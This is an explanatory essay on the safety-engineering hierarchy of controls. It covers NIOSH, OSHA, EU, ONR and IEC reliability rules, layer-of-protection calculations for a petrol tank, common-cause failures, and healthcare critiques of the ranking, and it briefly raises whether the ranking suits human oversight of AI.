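# The hierarchy of controls: why safety engineering prefers engineered to human safeguards, and whether that suits AI oversight

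## What the hierarchy of controls says and where it is required

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking that safety engineers use to decide how to protect people from a hazard, meaning any source of possible harm, such as a toxic solvent or a live cable. The first choice is to remove the hazard, and the second is to replace it with something less harmful. Engineering controls come third. They are physical or automatic safeguards that work without anyone having to decide or remember to act. Administrative controls come fourth and depend on what people do. They include procedures, training, warnings, second checks and supervision. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last. Regulators in several industries have written some version of this order into their rules. The hierarchy is also relevant to AI, because the law on AI systems that make decisions often relies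 on human supervision, which the hierarchy ranks low.

### A press that can crush a hand

A mechanical power press shapes metal by driving a ram down onto a die. An operator who feeds it by hand puts their fingers under the ram. A positive clutch makes this more dangerous because, once it is tripped, nobody can stop the ram until it completes its stroke.

The firm could eliminate the hazard by redesigning its product so that it no longer needs the pressed part, and then no hand would ever be at risk from pressing it. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, publishes the best-known version of the ranking. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* puts elimination first because "no exposure can occur".

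Substitution replaces the source of a hazard with a safer one. NIOSH gives the example of printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones. For the press, substitution might mean using a machine with an opening too narrow for a finger, or making the part another way. NIOSH warns that the new risks should be compared with the old. For example, a firm that glues a joint instead of pressing it together replaces a crushing hazard with any hazards from the glue.

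If the firm keeps the press, it can use engineering controls to keep hands away from the ram. *Risk Reduction Strategies* (Jensen, 2007) uses this machine as an example and gives it two buttons, one for each hand, so that both hands are a safe distance away when the stroke starts. A fixed guard is another engineering control. So is an interlock, which blocks an action or stops a machine unless a safe condition is met. For example, an interlocked gate keeps the ram still until the gate has closed.

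These devices differ considerably in quality. NIOSH's criteria for an effective engineering control include that it is part of the original design, resists interference by users, needs little action from them and does not get in the way of the work. Two-hand buttons meet these criteria only fairly well. They don't protect a helper who reaches in from the side, and on a simple version an operator in a hurry can wedge one button down to free a hand.

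Administrative controls come next. The firm can train operators, forbid them to reach into the die, slow the line, and require them to cut and lock off the power before clearing a jam. NIOSH also lists job rotation, but its usefulness depends on the hazard. Rotation lowers each worker's exposure to noise, whereas with a crushing hazard it mostly changes which worker is at risk.

The bottom level offers little protection in this case. Gloves protect against the sharp edges of the sheet metal, but no glove will protect a hand from the ram.

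NIOSH explains the order by how much each level depends on human effort. The top three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continual effort from workers and their supervisors. This is a claim about reliability, though the NIOSH page gives no failure probabilities to support it. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but the simplest and cheapest when the process is still being designed. Engineering controls can cost more upfront than training or gloves, but NIOSH expects them to cost less to run, especially where they protect many workers.

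The lower levels of the hierarchy are not optional. According to NIOSH, employers must provide protective equipment when other methods cannot reduce exposure to a safe level, including while they are still installing better controls. Galley, who runs incident investigations, objects in *What is the Hierarchy of Controls?* to calling protective equipment "least effective", arguing that the label can discourage people from wearing it. Galley would instead call the hierarchy a scale of preference, from measures that act earliest in the chain of causes to those that act last.

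The boundaries between levels are also less clear than the usual inverted pyramid diagram suggests. Jensen classifies replacing diesel forklifts with battery ones as elimination, because it removes the carbon monoxide, but another engineer would call it substitution. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* counts simplifying complex instructions as substitution, although instructions work only if people follow them. A disagreement about which level a safeguard belongs to may therefore be partly about definitions.

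### Where the ranking came from

The idea behind the hierarchy of controls predates the name. Galley traces it to Carl Hansen, who proposed in 1915 that engineers take responsibility for the hazards their machines create. At the time, factories left safety largely to workers.

Accounts agree that the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, turned this into a ranking, but they disagree about when. The Texas Department of Insurance and NSA's *A deeper look at the hierarchy of controls*, an article from a seller of protective clothing, give 1950, while Galley gives 1955. None of the three gives the title of the Council's publication. The later date may refer to the third edition of the Council's *Accident prevention manual for industrial operations*, which a library record dates to 1955. An earlier edition or a pamphlet might explain the 1950 date, but this is a guess. Hansen's proposal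 is the earliest document that any of these accounts cites. It contains the principle of designing for safety, but nothing in Galley's summary suggests that it contained the levels.

William Haddon, a leading figure in injury control, published another way of sorting safeguards in 1973. His ten strategies treated injury as a transfer of energy and ranged from never creating the hazard, through separating it from people in time or space, to repairing the damage afterwards. Haddon's list includes rescue and rehabilitation, which the hierarchy leaves out. Jensen thought the hierarchy too coarse for a design team and proposed nine strategies similar to Haddon's, one for eliminating a hazard and eight for reducing its risks, grouped into a hierarchy of three levels. Jensen counted between three and six levels in the hierarchies then in circulation.

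NIOSH launched the Prevention through Design initiative in 2007 to get hazards dealt with while buildings, tools and work processes are still being planned. The initiative popularized the five-level hierarchy that most people now learn.

### From advice to rule

In the United States the hierarchy is partly advice and partly law, which helps explain why descriptions of its status conflict. The Texas Department of Insurance writes that it entered government regulation when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, was created in 1970. NSA says that OSHA lists the hierarchy among its recommended practices, which do not bind employers. It adds that OSHA can, in limited circumstances, penalise an employer for ignoring an industry standard, under the general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards.

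No single OSHA rule requires all five levels for every hazard, but particular rules require parts of the order. The rule on respirators is the clearest case. An employer must first prevent contamination of the air, as far as feasible, by engineering measures such as enclosing the process or ventilating it, and may use respirators only where those measures are not feasible or while they are being put in place. The rule counts the use of less toxic materials as an engineering measure, so substitution is not a separate level. OSHA's noise rule is looser, because it ranks feasible engineering and administrative controls equally, with hearing protection after both. For machines such as presses, OSHA's general rule on guarding allows special hand tools that keep fingers out of the danger zone, but only in addition to a guard, not as a replacement for one.

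WorkSafeBC, the regulator in British Columbia, gives a broader instruction. It tells employers to always follow the hierarchy when they choose a safeguard, and its examples of hazardous moving parts include the dies of punch presses.

The European Union's framework directive on safety at work, Directive 89/391/EEC of 1989, gives employers nine general principles of prevention. The list starts with avoiding risks and then evaluating those that remain. Combating risks at source and replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous come further down, and giving workers appropriate instructions comes last. Only one principle states an explicit priority, which is to put collective protection before individual protection. For example, a ventilation system that serves everyone in a room takes priority over a mask for each person. The directive therefore ranks controls less strictly than NIOSH's pyramid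 does, but it has legal force because every member state must carry it into national law.

Standards for designers use a shorter sequence. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, by Laughery and colleagues, describes it for consumer products as designing the hazard out, then guarding against it, then warning about it. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100, the international standard on the safety of machinery, has the same three steps. The designer first removes or reduces the hazard itself through inherently safer design, then adds safeguards such as guards and interlocks, and finally informs the user about the remaining risk. The standard is voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 made these steps a legal requirement for machines sold in the EU. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, also has three steps: safe design and manufacture,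 then protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, then safety information and, where appropriate, training.

Machine designers have little control over training and protective equipment, because the employer who buys the machine has to supply them. Nix (2011), in *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls*, ranks the designer's and employer's measures for machinery in a single list, with inherently safe design first, followed by engineering controls, information for use, administrative controls and protective equipment. Nix also thinks some other approaches are as effective as the hierarchy and less rigid.

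The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E (2012) sets an "order of precedence" for controlling hazards in the design of military systems. Engineers should first eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered features or devices, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment share the last place. Warning devices rank above procedures because they detect the danger, even though a person still has to respond. The standard also recognises that cost, schedule and performance limit how far a programme can reduce the risk, a point omitted from the pyramid diagram displayed in factories.

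NSA reports that NFPA 70E, a US consensus standard on electrical safety, moved the hierarchy from an informational note into its main text in 2018, and that this version has six levels. The extra level is awareness, meaning that workers know a hazard is there.

### The nuclear version

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a version that pays closest attention to how a safeguard starts working. Its inspectors judge the safety of nuclear sites against a set of assessment principles, which ONR is now revising. In the draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the ranking is principle KP.7, "Hierarchy of safety characteristics". It prefers passive measures to active ones, and active measures to administrative ones. A passive measure needs little or nothing to make it work: no signal, moving parts, working fluid or outside power. KP.7 then sets out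 an order in which a plant should deliver its safety functions:

1. passive safety measures;
2. active engineered measures that start automatically;
3. active engineered measures that somebody has to bring into service by hand;
4. administrative safety measures.

ONR's reason is that it expects a measure with many passive aspects to be generally more reliable than one with few, and an automatic measure to be more reliable than a manual or administrative one. It also treats passivity as a matter of degree. A fixed radiation shield is fully passive, while some measures work passively once an active device has started them.

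According to a note under the list, providing an item near the top does not rule out items lower down where they can contribute to defence in depth. This is ONR's term for several independent barriers, each there in case the one before it fails. Engineers in other industries call such a barrier a layer of protection. Under the draft's principle on defence in depth, procedures count as barriers alongside design features and equipment. Jensen gives the example of a room that may contain flammable vapour. Ventilation keeps the concentration down, rules keep ignition sources out, monitors detect a build-up, and an automatic system puts out any fire. The rules rank below the ventilation, but that is no reason to drop them. KP.7 is therefore guidance on what a plant should rely on most, and a plant that followed it could still have many procedures.

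KP.7 differs from NIOSH's pyramid in two more ways. Its list omits elimination because a separate principle, KP.5, covers it. Under KP.5, a facility should aim for a design that eliminates hazards instead of controlling them, for instance by holding less of a harmful substance or keeping it in a less harmful physical or chemical state. KP.7's third item also has no counterpart among NIOSH's five levels. A pump that an operator must switch on is an engineered device, but it protects nobody until the operator acts. Under NIOSH's scheme, an engineer would have to decide whether that pump is an engineering control or an administrative one, while ONR ranks it between the two.

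The draft is not yet in force. ONR took comments until 18 September 2026 and aimed to publish the final text in December (*Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, ONR, 2026), but it does not appear to be out as of early December. Until it is, inspectors use the current edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2014), last revised in January 2020. That edition has the same four items in the same order, with the same note, plus a fifth for measures that mitigate a release, such as filtration. Adopting the draft would therefore change little about the ranking, and the consultation document (ONR, 2026) does not single out the hierarchy as a change.

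Neither edition makes the ranking a legal requirement. Most of the principles describe what "should" happen, and ONR tells inspectors to put the overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each one. Operators may propose a different approach if they can show that it is equally safe. The law does require them to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the hierarchy to help judge whether they have.

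### The person protected and the person as safeguard

In these schemes, a person can be someone to protect, a safeguard, or both. A guard on a press protects the operator's hand, but an operator who obeys a rule to keep clear of the die is also a safeguard. At the lower levels of the occupational hierarchy, the same worker usually has both roles and bears the harm from any lapse. A nuclear operator who starts a cooling pump by hand is mainly a safeguard for other people, as is the human overseer that the EU's AI Act provides for.

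The difference affects how far the reasoning behind the hierarchy applies. Part of the case for the hierarchy was always fairness to workers. In Galley's account of the history, the aim was to get companies to design safer systems instead of blaming workers, and to prefer the solutions that burdened workers least. That argument is much weaker when the person is overseeing a process that endangers somebody else. The argument from reliability still applies, but it is then almost the only reason for the ranking.

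The two roles are easiest to confuse when a task is automated. Suppose the firm installs a robot arm to feed the press. NIOSH defines elimination as removing the hazard at its source, so on a literal reading the firm has not eliminated the hazard, because the ram comes down as hard as before. But NIOSH prefers elimination because it leaves no exposure, and the robot arm achieves this by keeping workers' hands away from the die. Jensen's examples follow this second reading. Jensen counts replacing tank cars that workers fill from the top with cars that fill from below as eliminating the hazard of a fall, because nobody has to climb up any more, even though gravity, the source of the hazard, remains. A firm that automates a task can likewise claim the top level of the hierarchy because it has removed the exposed worker.

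Jensen accepts that elimination may work nearly all of the time without being completely reliable. The robot-fed press is like that, since a technician will eventually reach in to clear a jam and will need an interlock or a locked-off switch. Jensen is also not wholly consistent. In the same article, Jensen classes putting a dangerous conveyor roller in a room where nobody works as separation, a lesser strategy, although, like the robot-fed press, it leaves the hazard running with no one beside it.

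The operator was probably also doing other things, such as noticing a badly placed blank or hearing that a die had cracked. Replacing the operator with a robot removes those checks too, unless the firm finds another way to do them. That loss is easy to accept for a press that maims people. It is harder to accept in a control room, where the operator is in little danger and is there mainly to protect others. Removing that operator reduces exposure very little but takes away a safeguard, so the argument for elimination does not apply. An engineer who wants to do it has to show that the automatic device will do the operator's job more reliably.

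## The case for ranking engineered safeguards above people

The first argument for replacing an operator with a device is that operators tire, forget steps and work under pressure to keep production going, when the right safety action may be to stop it. Where a plant relies on a quick human response, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for the regulator's nuclear inspectors, advises them to look for regular training in the decision itself, because such actions are rare, matter for safety and may be expensive. A device that shuts a valve when liquid reaches a set level does so regardless of the production target.

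Engineers can also estimate how reliable a device is, at least a simple one. Suppose a level switch develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years, and technicians test it every six months and repair any fault they find. A fault will go unnoticed for three months on average, so the switch is out of action for about three months in every 50 years, or 0.5% of the time. Its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed, is therefore 0.005. If technicians test it only every five years, that probability rises to 0.05.

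A figure like this is harder to produce for a person. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by specialists from industry and the British regulator, tells sites that rely on people to check training records, run exercises and devise something comparable to the functional test of a device. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) accepts reliance on human action even where a safeguard has to be very dependable, provided the firm shows that the action is reliable enough and will stay so for the life of the plant. But it prefers automatic means "wherever possible", and warns that firms which choose manual arrangements to save money usually take on very onerous demands.

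People do the testing, which makes the contrast less sharp. ONR counts maintenance, testing and calibration among the services that a safety system depends on. An engineered safeguard still relies on somebody remembering to test it, but people can do that work beforehand, on a schedule, with time to catch a mistake, instead of having to remember something at the moment of danger.

### Multiplying the layers

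Layer-of-protection analysis puts this comparison into numbers. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces it to the 1990s, when the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, developed it with Dow and other companies. The analyst takes one accident, such as a tank overflowing, and estimates how often something will happen that would cause it if nothing intervened. This is the initiating event. The analyst then multiplies its frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each layer of protection:

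accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

If the result is above the target, the firm adds a layer or improves one. When several initiating events can cause the same accident, the analyst should repeat the calculation for each and add the results. Some analysts look only at the worst one. In Chambers's example, this makes a fairly modest safety system look sufficient, when the total requires one more than three times as reliable.

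The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore requires each layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do, and acts in time. An alarm alone is not a layer because it cannot stop the flow. The layer must also include the operator who hears the alarm, any radio link to a colleague, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. On the strictest reading of independence, two safeguards that share a sensor, a valve or a person count as one.

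Engineers sort automatic safety systems into four safety integrity levels. Each level is a range of failure probabilities for the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. The ranges below come from the international standard IEC 61508 and apply to systems that have to act no more than about once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Average demands per failure |
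|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A firm cannot claim a level just by buying a good switch, because IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, also governs how the firm designs, tests and modifies the system. The nuclear industry has its own scheme, in which ONR links three classes of system to failure probabilities. The most demanding, Class 1, covers the same range as levels 3 and 4 together.

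### What an operator may count for

Analysts usually assume that an operator will fail to deal with an alarm about one time in ten. British guidance from the Process Safety Leadership Group uses the same figure, taken from IEC 61511, to limit the reliability a firm may claim when the alarm comes through the plant's ordinary control system. This limit is not a measurement of how often people miss alarms, and it also applies to automatic protection that does not meet the standard.

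Chambers, a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive who helped write that guidance, illustrates the consequence with a petrol tank that has three layers of protection: an operator who responds to an alarm, a second operator who checks the level, and an automatic trip that stops the flow if the level gets too high. Because the trip does not meet the standard, it gets a failure probability of 0.1, the same as each operator. To claim a lower figure, the firm would have to design, test and manage the trip as the standard requires.

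A firm also may not claim that its ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, whether it is fully automatic or depends on an operator.

People can achieve a failure probability much lower than 0.1 at familiar tasks. Chambers assumes that operators line up the wrong tank only once in 200 transfers, a failure probability of 0.005. At a site that makes 50 transfers a year, that would still mean one such mistake every four years on average. Chambers does not endorse these numbers for use elsewhere, though they are typical of those in the studies that companies submit. A small chance of error adds up when people repeat a task all year, which may be why even a careful workforce needs a backup.

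The ceiling of 0.1 also comes with conditions. There must be enough time to stop the transfer safely. An operator who has already failed to stop the filling at the right level may get no credit for responding to the alarm that follows, since whatever distracted them may still be distracting them. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit for occasional, unscheduled checks for an overflow. It also warns about operators who come to use an alarm as their normal cue to stop filling. An alarm used this way has become part of the control system, with no backup if it fails.

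A firm that wants to claim a higher reliability figure for its operators' response can install what the industry calls a highly managed alarm, which requires a much more detailed assessment of reliability, including the operator's part in it. But Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, reports that industry guidance advises against such alarms wherever a reliable system could take the action automatically.

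### A tank that can overflow

A simple example with illustrative figures shows the effect of these numbers. A pipeline fills a petrol tank, and about once in ten years something goes wrong that would make the tank overflow if no person or device intervened. This initiating event has a frequency of 0.1 a year. The firm wants no more than one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Overflows per year |
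|---|---|---|
| Operator alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Operator alarm and second human check | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Operator alarm and automatic trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Alarm and trip on one shared switch | 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Alarm and trip on one shared switch, plus a separate human check | 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 | 0.00005 |

With the alarm alone, the firm can expect an overflow once a century. A second human check reduces this to once in 1,000 years, which is still ten times the target frequency. If the firm instead installs a trip with a failure probability of 0.005, which is within safety integrity level 2, the frequency falls to once in 20,000 years and meets the target.

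In theory, three human checks would also just meet it. The firm would need three people who each had a separate way to read the level and stop the flow, and who did not rely on one another. That last condition is hard to guarantee, which is a large part of the practical case for the trip. If the second checker trusts the first and so misses half of what the first missed, two checks give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.005 overflows a year, which is only twice as good as one check.

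The trip can have the same weakness. Suppose that the alarm and the trip both take their signal from one level switch, which is dead with probability 0.005, and that the trip has no other way to fail. When the switch is dead, the trip does nothing and the alarm stays silent, so even an alert operator gets no warning. The tank overflows 0.0005 times a year, five times the target. An analyst who multiplied the layers as if they were independent would have got 0.00005 and approved the design. Brazier describes this fault at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where one faulty switch disabled both the alarm and the trip before the explosion of 2005.

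Even with the shared switch, the trip prevents more overflows than two independent human checks, which would allow 0.001 a year, so the firm is right to want it. But another device on the same switch would add nothing, so it should not be the next improvement. A technician who misses one problem in ten would still cut the frequency tenfold if they measured the level by other means and could stop the flow with other equipment. The arithmetic is a reason to prefer automation to people only while the layers are independent.

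### When one cause disables several safeguards

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: two or more safeguards fail for one shared reason, so together they protect less than their separate failure rates suggest. In the petrol tank that Chambers analyses, for example, one event that can lead to an explosion is a level gauge sticking during filling. On Chambers's figures, this happens about one-eighteenth as often as operators send fuel to the wrong tank. But the high-level alarm takes its reading from the gauge, so Chambers counts the alarm as no protection when the gauge has stuck. Chambers calculates that the stuck gauge leads to more than half as many explosions as sending fuel to the wrong tank.

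The example may contain another shared part, which Chambers does not discuss. The second operator checks the level independently but stops the flow by setting off the trip, which also counts as a separate layer. If the trip's valve sticks, both layers fail. Unless the operator's command works through separate equipment, the two would count as one layer under the strict rule, and the estimated frequency could be up to ten times higher. If a specialist's published example can raise this question, ordinary studies probably miss such links too. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined a sample of studies from the fuel industry. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, it found that the lists of initiating events were incomplete, so firms may have underestimated how often their safeguards would have to work.

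Adding copies of a device does little to prevent failures with a shared cause. Engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable an identical component. Suppose either of two identical switches can stop a flow, and each fails with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, that probability rises to about 0.001. A third identical switch would barely change it, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from causes that disable every switch at once.

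ONR makes the same point in its draft principles, which give design errors, software errors, maintenance mistakes, fire and flood as examples of shared causes. The remedies are diversity (doing the same job with different technology) and segregation (keeping the equipment apart). Both add work. For example, if a plant uses two kinds of sensor, its staff have to test and maintain both.

In its guide to safety systems, ONR turns these doubts into limits on what a firm may claim:

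- A safeguard gets no credit if it might fail along with the system whose fault it should catch, for instance because it is part of that system.
- A safeguard that shares components with some other system can normally claim a failure probability of about 0.1.
- Safeguards that all use the same technology should not claim better than 0.0001, with rare exceptions down to 0.00001.
- A safeguard that uses complex technology can claim only about 0.1, which the guide interprets as 0.3, unless the firm makes a strong case for a better figure.

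Under the limit on complex technology, a complex automatic safeguard in a nuclear plant may get less credit, without special justification, than the process industry gives a fuel depot operator who answers an alarm. The comparison is loose because the two industries use different rules, but it fits the pattern in the tank example. There, a device ranks above a person because the firm can show how the device fails, which is harder to do when the device is more complex.

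### The first thirty minutes after a fault

Nuclear regulators apply the preference for automation most strictly just after a fault. Under its current principles, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically in response to any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in under 30 minutes, and no human intervention should be necessary for about 30 minutes. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association sets the same period for existing reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that a conservative analysis might allow at least 30 minutes before assuming that operators act in the control room, and 60 minutes before assuming that they act elsewhere in the plant.

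These bodies count the time from different moments. The European association counts from the initiating event. ONR's guide counts from when the plant shows operators that a safety system has to act, though it notes that the two moments are often almost the same. ONR's draft principles count from the fault, which would bring Britain closer to the European rule.

The 30-minute rule is meant to make designers provide enough automatic protection, for example enough cooling water that nobody has to start a pump early on. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a study of how long operators need, and says any such estimate would depend on the event and the plant. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes at the start of an event, when they are under stress and face many alarms before they understand what has happened. That premise is plausible, but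 it supports having a period of automatic protection more strongly than it supports any particular length.

Suppose a cooling system must start within 50 minutes of the first indication, and an operator needs 10 minutes to start it. Under the rule, the safety case may assume that the operator begins after 30 minutes and finishes after 40, which leaves a margin of 10. If analysis shows that operators need 45 minutes to diagnose the fault, they would finish after 55 minutes, which is too late, so the designer has to automate the action or change the plant. If the system must start within 20 minutes, the designer should automate it from the outset. ONR adds that time may not be the main influence on whether operators succeed, and that inspectors should also consider the design of the controls, the procedures and the training.

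The half-hour rule limits what a designer may rely on operators to do, but operators may still act during that time. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed. The design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly and is still needed.

The rule also has exceptions. ONR does not apply it to estimates of overall risk, which use realistic timings, or to severe accidents beyond those that the plant's main safety systems must handle. Those running older plants can argue that automation is not reasonably practicable. Those running simpler facilities can argue that half an hour is excessive. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already in control of the load, faces few possible faults, and should always respond by stopping. This exception shows that the rule guards against relying on a person to work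 out what is going on. Where a single obvious action is always safe, ONR will consider crediting a person with a much faster response.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once considered developing criteria for operator actions that matter to safety. NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* records that staff later closed the issue because other measures had dealt with the concern, including better operator training and licensing, which are administrative controls. A US industry standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to calculate and validate the time for actions that operators must complete within a limit.

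### A plant that needs fewer safeguards

Trips, alarms and operators are additions to a plant that is dangerous without them. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer and safety adviser at the company ICI, argued in the 1978 article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* that designers turn to such additions too soon. A designer should first try to hold less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, or use it in a less dangerous form, such as at a lower temperature. Kletz also urged designers to keep plants simple, because a simple plant has less equipment that can fail and gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. This approach became known as inherently safer design. It ranks above interlocks for much the same reason that interlocks rank above people: a chemical that is not on the site cannot escape, even if an interlock breaks or misses its test.

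A safety system can also create a new hazard if it operates at the wrong time or in an unexpected way, as ONR reminds its inspectors. In its draft principles, ONR says that safety systems should avoid complexity, and it distinguishes inherent safety from passive safety. A radiation shield, for example, provides passive rather than inherent safety because the radioactive material is still behind it.

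In layer-of-protection analysis, inherently safer design changes the inputs at the start of the calculation. In Chambers's example, sending fuel to the wrong tank accounts for just over a quarter of the expected explosions. Giving each tank its own pipeline would remove that cause without adding an alarm or a trip. Design can also change what happens when a tank overflows. The Process Safety Leadership Group excludes from its analysis any tank whose overflow is built so that no vapour cloud can form, because the explosion being analysed could not then happen. Such a tank is safer, but spilled petrol could still evaporate and catch fire.

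Reducing one hazard can increase another. Brazier, who puts inherently safer design at the top of an expanded hierarchy, points out that fewer and smaller tanks would reduce the fuel at a depot but might make overfilling more likely. Lower pipeline pressure could require extra pumping stations, each with its own risks. Deliveries by road or rail would limit the size of a spill but put more fuel in transit. Brazier classes keeping the existing tanks less full as an administrative control, not inherently safer design, because the capacity is still there and the next manager can use it.

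Inherently safer design can also improve the human safeguards that remain. ONR's draft principles say that if a fault pushes a plant towards danger, conditions should change slowly. If a tank takes three hours to go from its alarm level to overflowing, an operator has time to find out what is wrong and ask a colleague to check. If it takes five minutes, there may be no time for either, and the firm will need an automatic trip.

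## The case for matching the safeguard to the hazard instead

How fast a tank fills can matter more than whether a person or a device monitors it. Some healthcare researchers generalise this point, arguing that a safeguard works when it suits the particular hazard and the organisation keeps it going, and that its type is a poor guide to whether it will meet either condition.

Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) make this argument in detail in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*. They assigned 42 measures that British hospital teams had planned to the NIOSH levels, found that most were administrative, and asked whether the fault lay with the hospitals or with the ranking. They did not check whether any of the measures worked, so their data cannot show which was at fault. Their objections to the ranking rest on reasoning, with some support from other people's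 studies.

### Quality, fit and upkeep

The first complaint is that the hierarchy sorts measures by their visible features, regardless of how good they are. Training is the main example, since a lecture and a simulated emergency that a whole team works through together both go into the administrative level as weak measures. Yet training may aim to improve technical knowledge, motivation or the safety culture of a ward, and Liberati and colleagues point out that it is key to some successful improvement programmes.

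Their own sorting illustrates the problem as well as training does. The administrative level included a trolley that keeps the equipment for treating sepsis in one place and a noticeboard naming the month's best performer. Unlike the noticeboard, the trolley is a physical object that helps whoever is on shift. The engineering level included prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The software guarantees that a check takes place, but the pharmacist still has to notice the mistake.

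Two of the researchers sorted the measures separately and agreed on 86% of them. But most measures went into one level, so two people sorting at random in the same proportions would agree on about 72%.

One objection to the ranking is that it treats each type of measure as if it worked the same way everywhere. If staff make a mistake because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more good than new equipment. The same problem can arise in factories. Petrucci (2020), in *Machine Safeguarding*, describes a worker who was cleaning the rollers of a dough machine, accidentally stepped on its foot pedal, and had a hand pulled between them. A guard over the rollers ranks high, but the worker would probably have taken it off to clean them. Petrucci, an engineer who defends the ranking, suggests widening the gap between the rollers during cleaning, and adds that an unguarded pedal was unsuitable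 for such a machine. Both remedies are also engineered, so although the case shows that a highly ranked safeguard can do nothing about the hazard, it gives no reason to think that a warning or a training course would have done better.

The remaining objection is that the hierarchy covers only the measure itself, not the organisation that has to adopt it. A new measure in a hospital needs managers who back it, influential clinicians who support it, and staff who accept it as a proper part of their work. Liberati and colleagues add that the hierarchy may also miss slow, indirect benefits of supposedly weak measures, such as a change in culture.

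This is true but incomplete, because devices depend on organisations too. Brazier reports that maintenance errors had left the level switch at Buncefield inoperable. For the ranking, it matters whether human safeguards need more upkeep than engineered ones, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Use of the Generating Options for Active Risk Control (GO-ARC) Technique*, Card, Simsekler and colleagues cite an analysis by James Bagian, a patient-safety specialist, of American hospital inspections. Compliance with engineered changes was essentially the same whether or not inspections were announced, but compliance with administrative controls was much lower when they were unannounced. These findings show whether hospitals kept a measure in place, not whether it prevented harm. Still, they suggest that taking the organisation's role into account may strengthen the case for devices.

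### Sorting safeguards without ranking them

Liberati and colleagues prefer unranked categories. They point to five strategies set out by Charles Vincent and René Amalberti, who both work on patient safety. One is to bring care up to established standards, and another is to improve working conditions and systems. A third, risk control, restricts what people may do, much as airlines ground flights to a city during a storm. The other two are building the capacity to notice and respond to problems, and planning how to limit harm and support people after something goes wrong.

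In this scheme, the right mix of safeguards depends on the setting. Radiotherapy staff can specify most of their work exactly, so standards and restrictions suit it. Nobody can impose a hospital procedure on the family of a patient with psychosis who lives at home, so it makes more sense to watch for early signs of trouble and respond quickly. Vincent and Amalberti also think that the most urgent task for many healthcare managers is getting staff to follow basic safety procedures, which the hierarchy would put near the bottom.

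The scheme is less help in choosing between two measures for the same problem. If a ward wants to stop patients from getting a double dose, the categories give no reason to prefer a pump that blocks it or a second check. Liberati and colleagues would ask for a theory of change, an explicit account of how each measure would act on the hazard, and they see little sense in judging a measure's effectiveness without one. That is reasonable, but a ward with two plausible accounts and no data still has to choose, and a general expectation that devices are more reliable is then some help. It is also easy to claim that a measure fits the hazard. Many accidents involve someone who did not know something, so a manager who wants to order a training course can usually argue that it matches the cause.

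Card and colleagues keep the hierarchy's levels but use them as prompts for ideas. People using their technique think of ways to eliminate the hazard, then of design controls, then of administrative controls. They also consider two questions missing from the usual hierarchy: how staff would detect that something was going wrong, and what they would have ready if it did.

They tested this in an online experiment that produced usable data from 65 people who work on safety and risk in healthcare. Everyone first brainstormed freely about a patient who died after an interrupted nurse added a drug to a drip twice. Everyone then considered a patient who walked out of a psychiatric unit behind a member of staff and died by suicide. For this second case, 24 people chosen at random used the prompts and the other 41 brainstormed as before. The share of ideas that were not administrative rose from 10%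 to 29% among those who used the prompts, and fell from 18% to 12% in the other group. People who used the prompts also came up with about seven administrative ideas each, twice as many as before.

The rise is not very surprising, since the prompts asked directly for ideas at the higher levels. The experiment also compared the methods on only one scenario and counted ideas without testing them. Some of the ideas counted as elimination, the top category, were odd. One was "Eliminate psychiatric services from the facility", and another was having the pharmacy mix all intravenous drugs, although pharmacy staff can be interrupted too. The study relies on the ranking and has the same problem of sorting by type.

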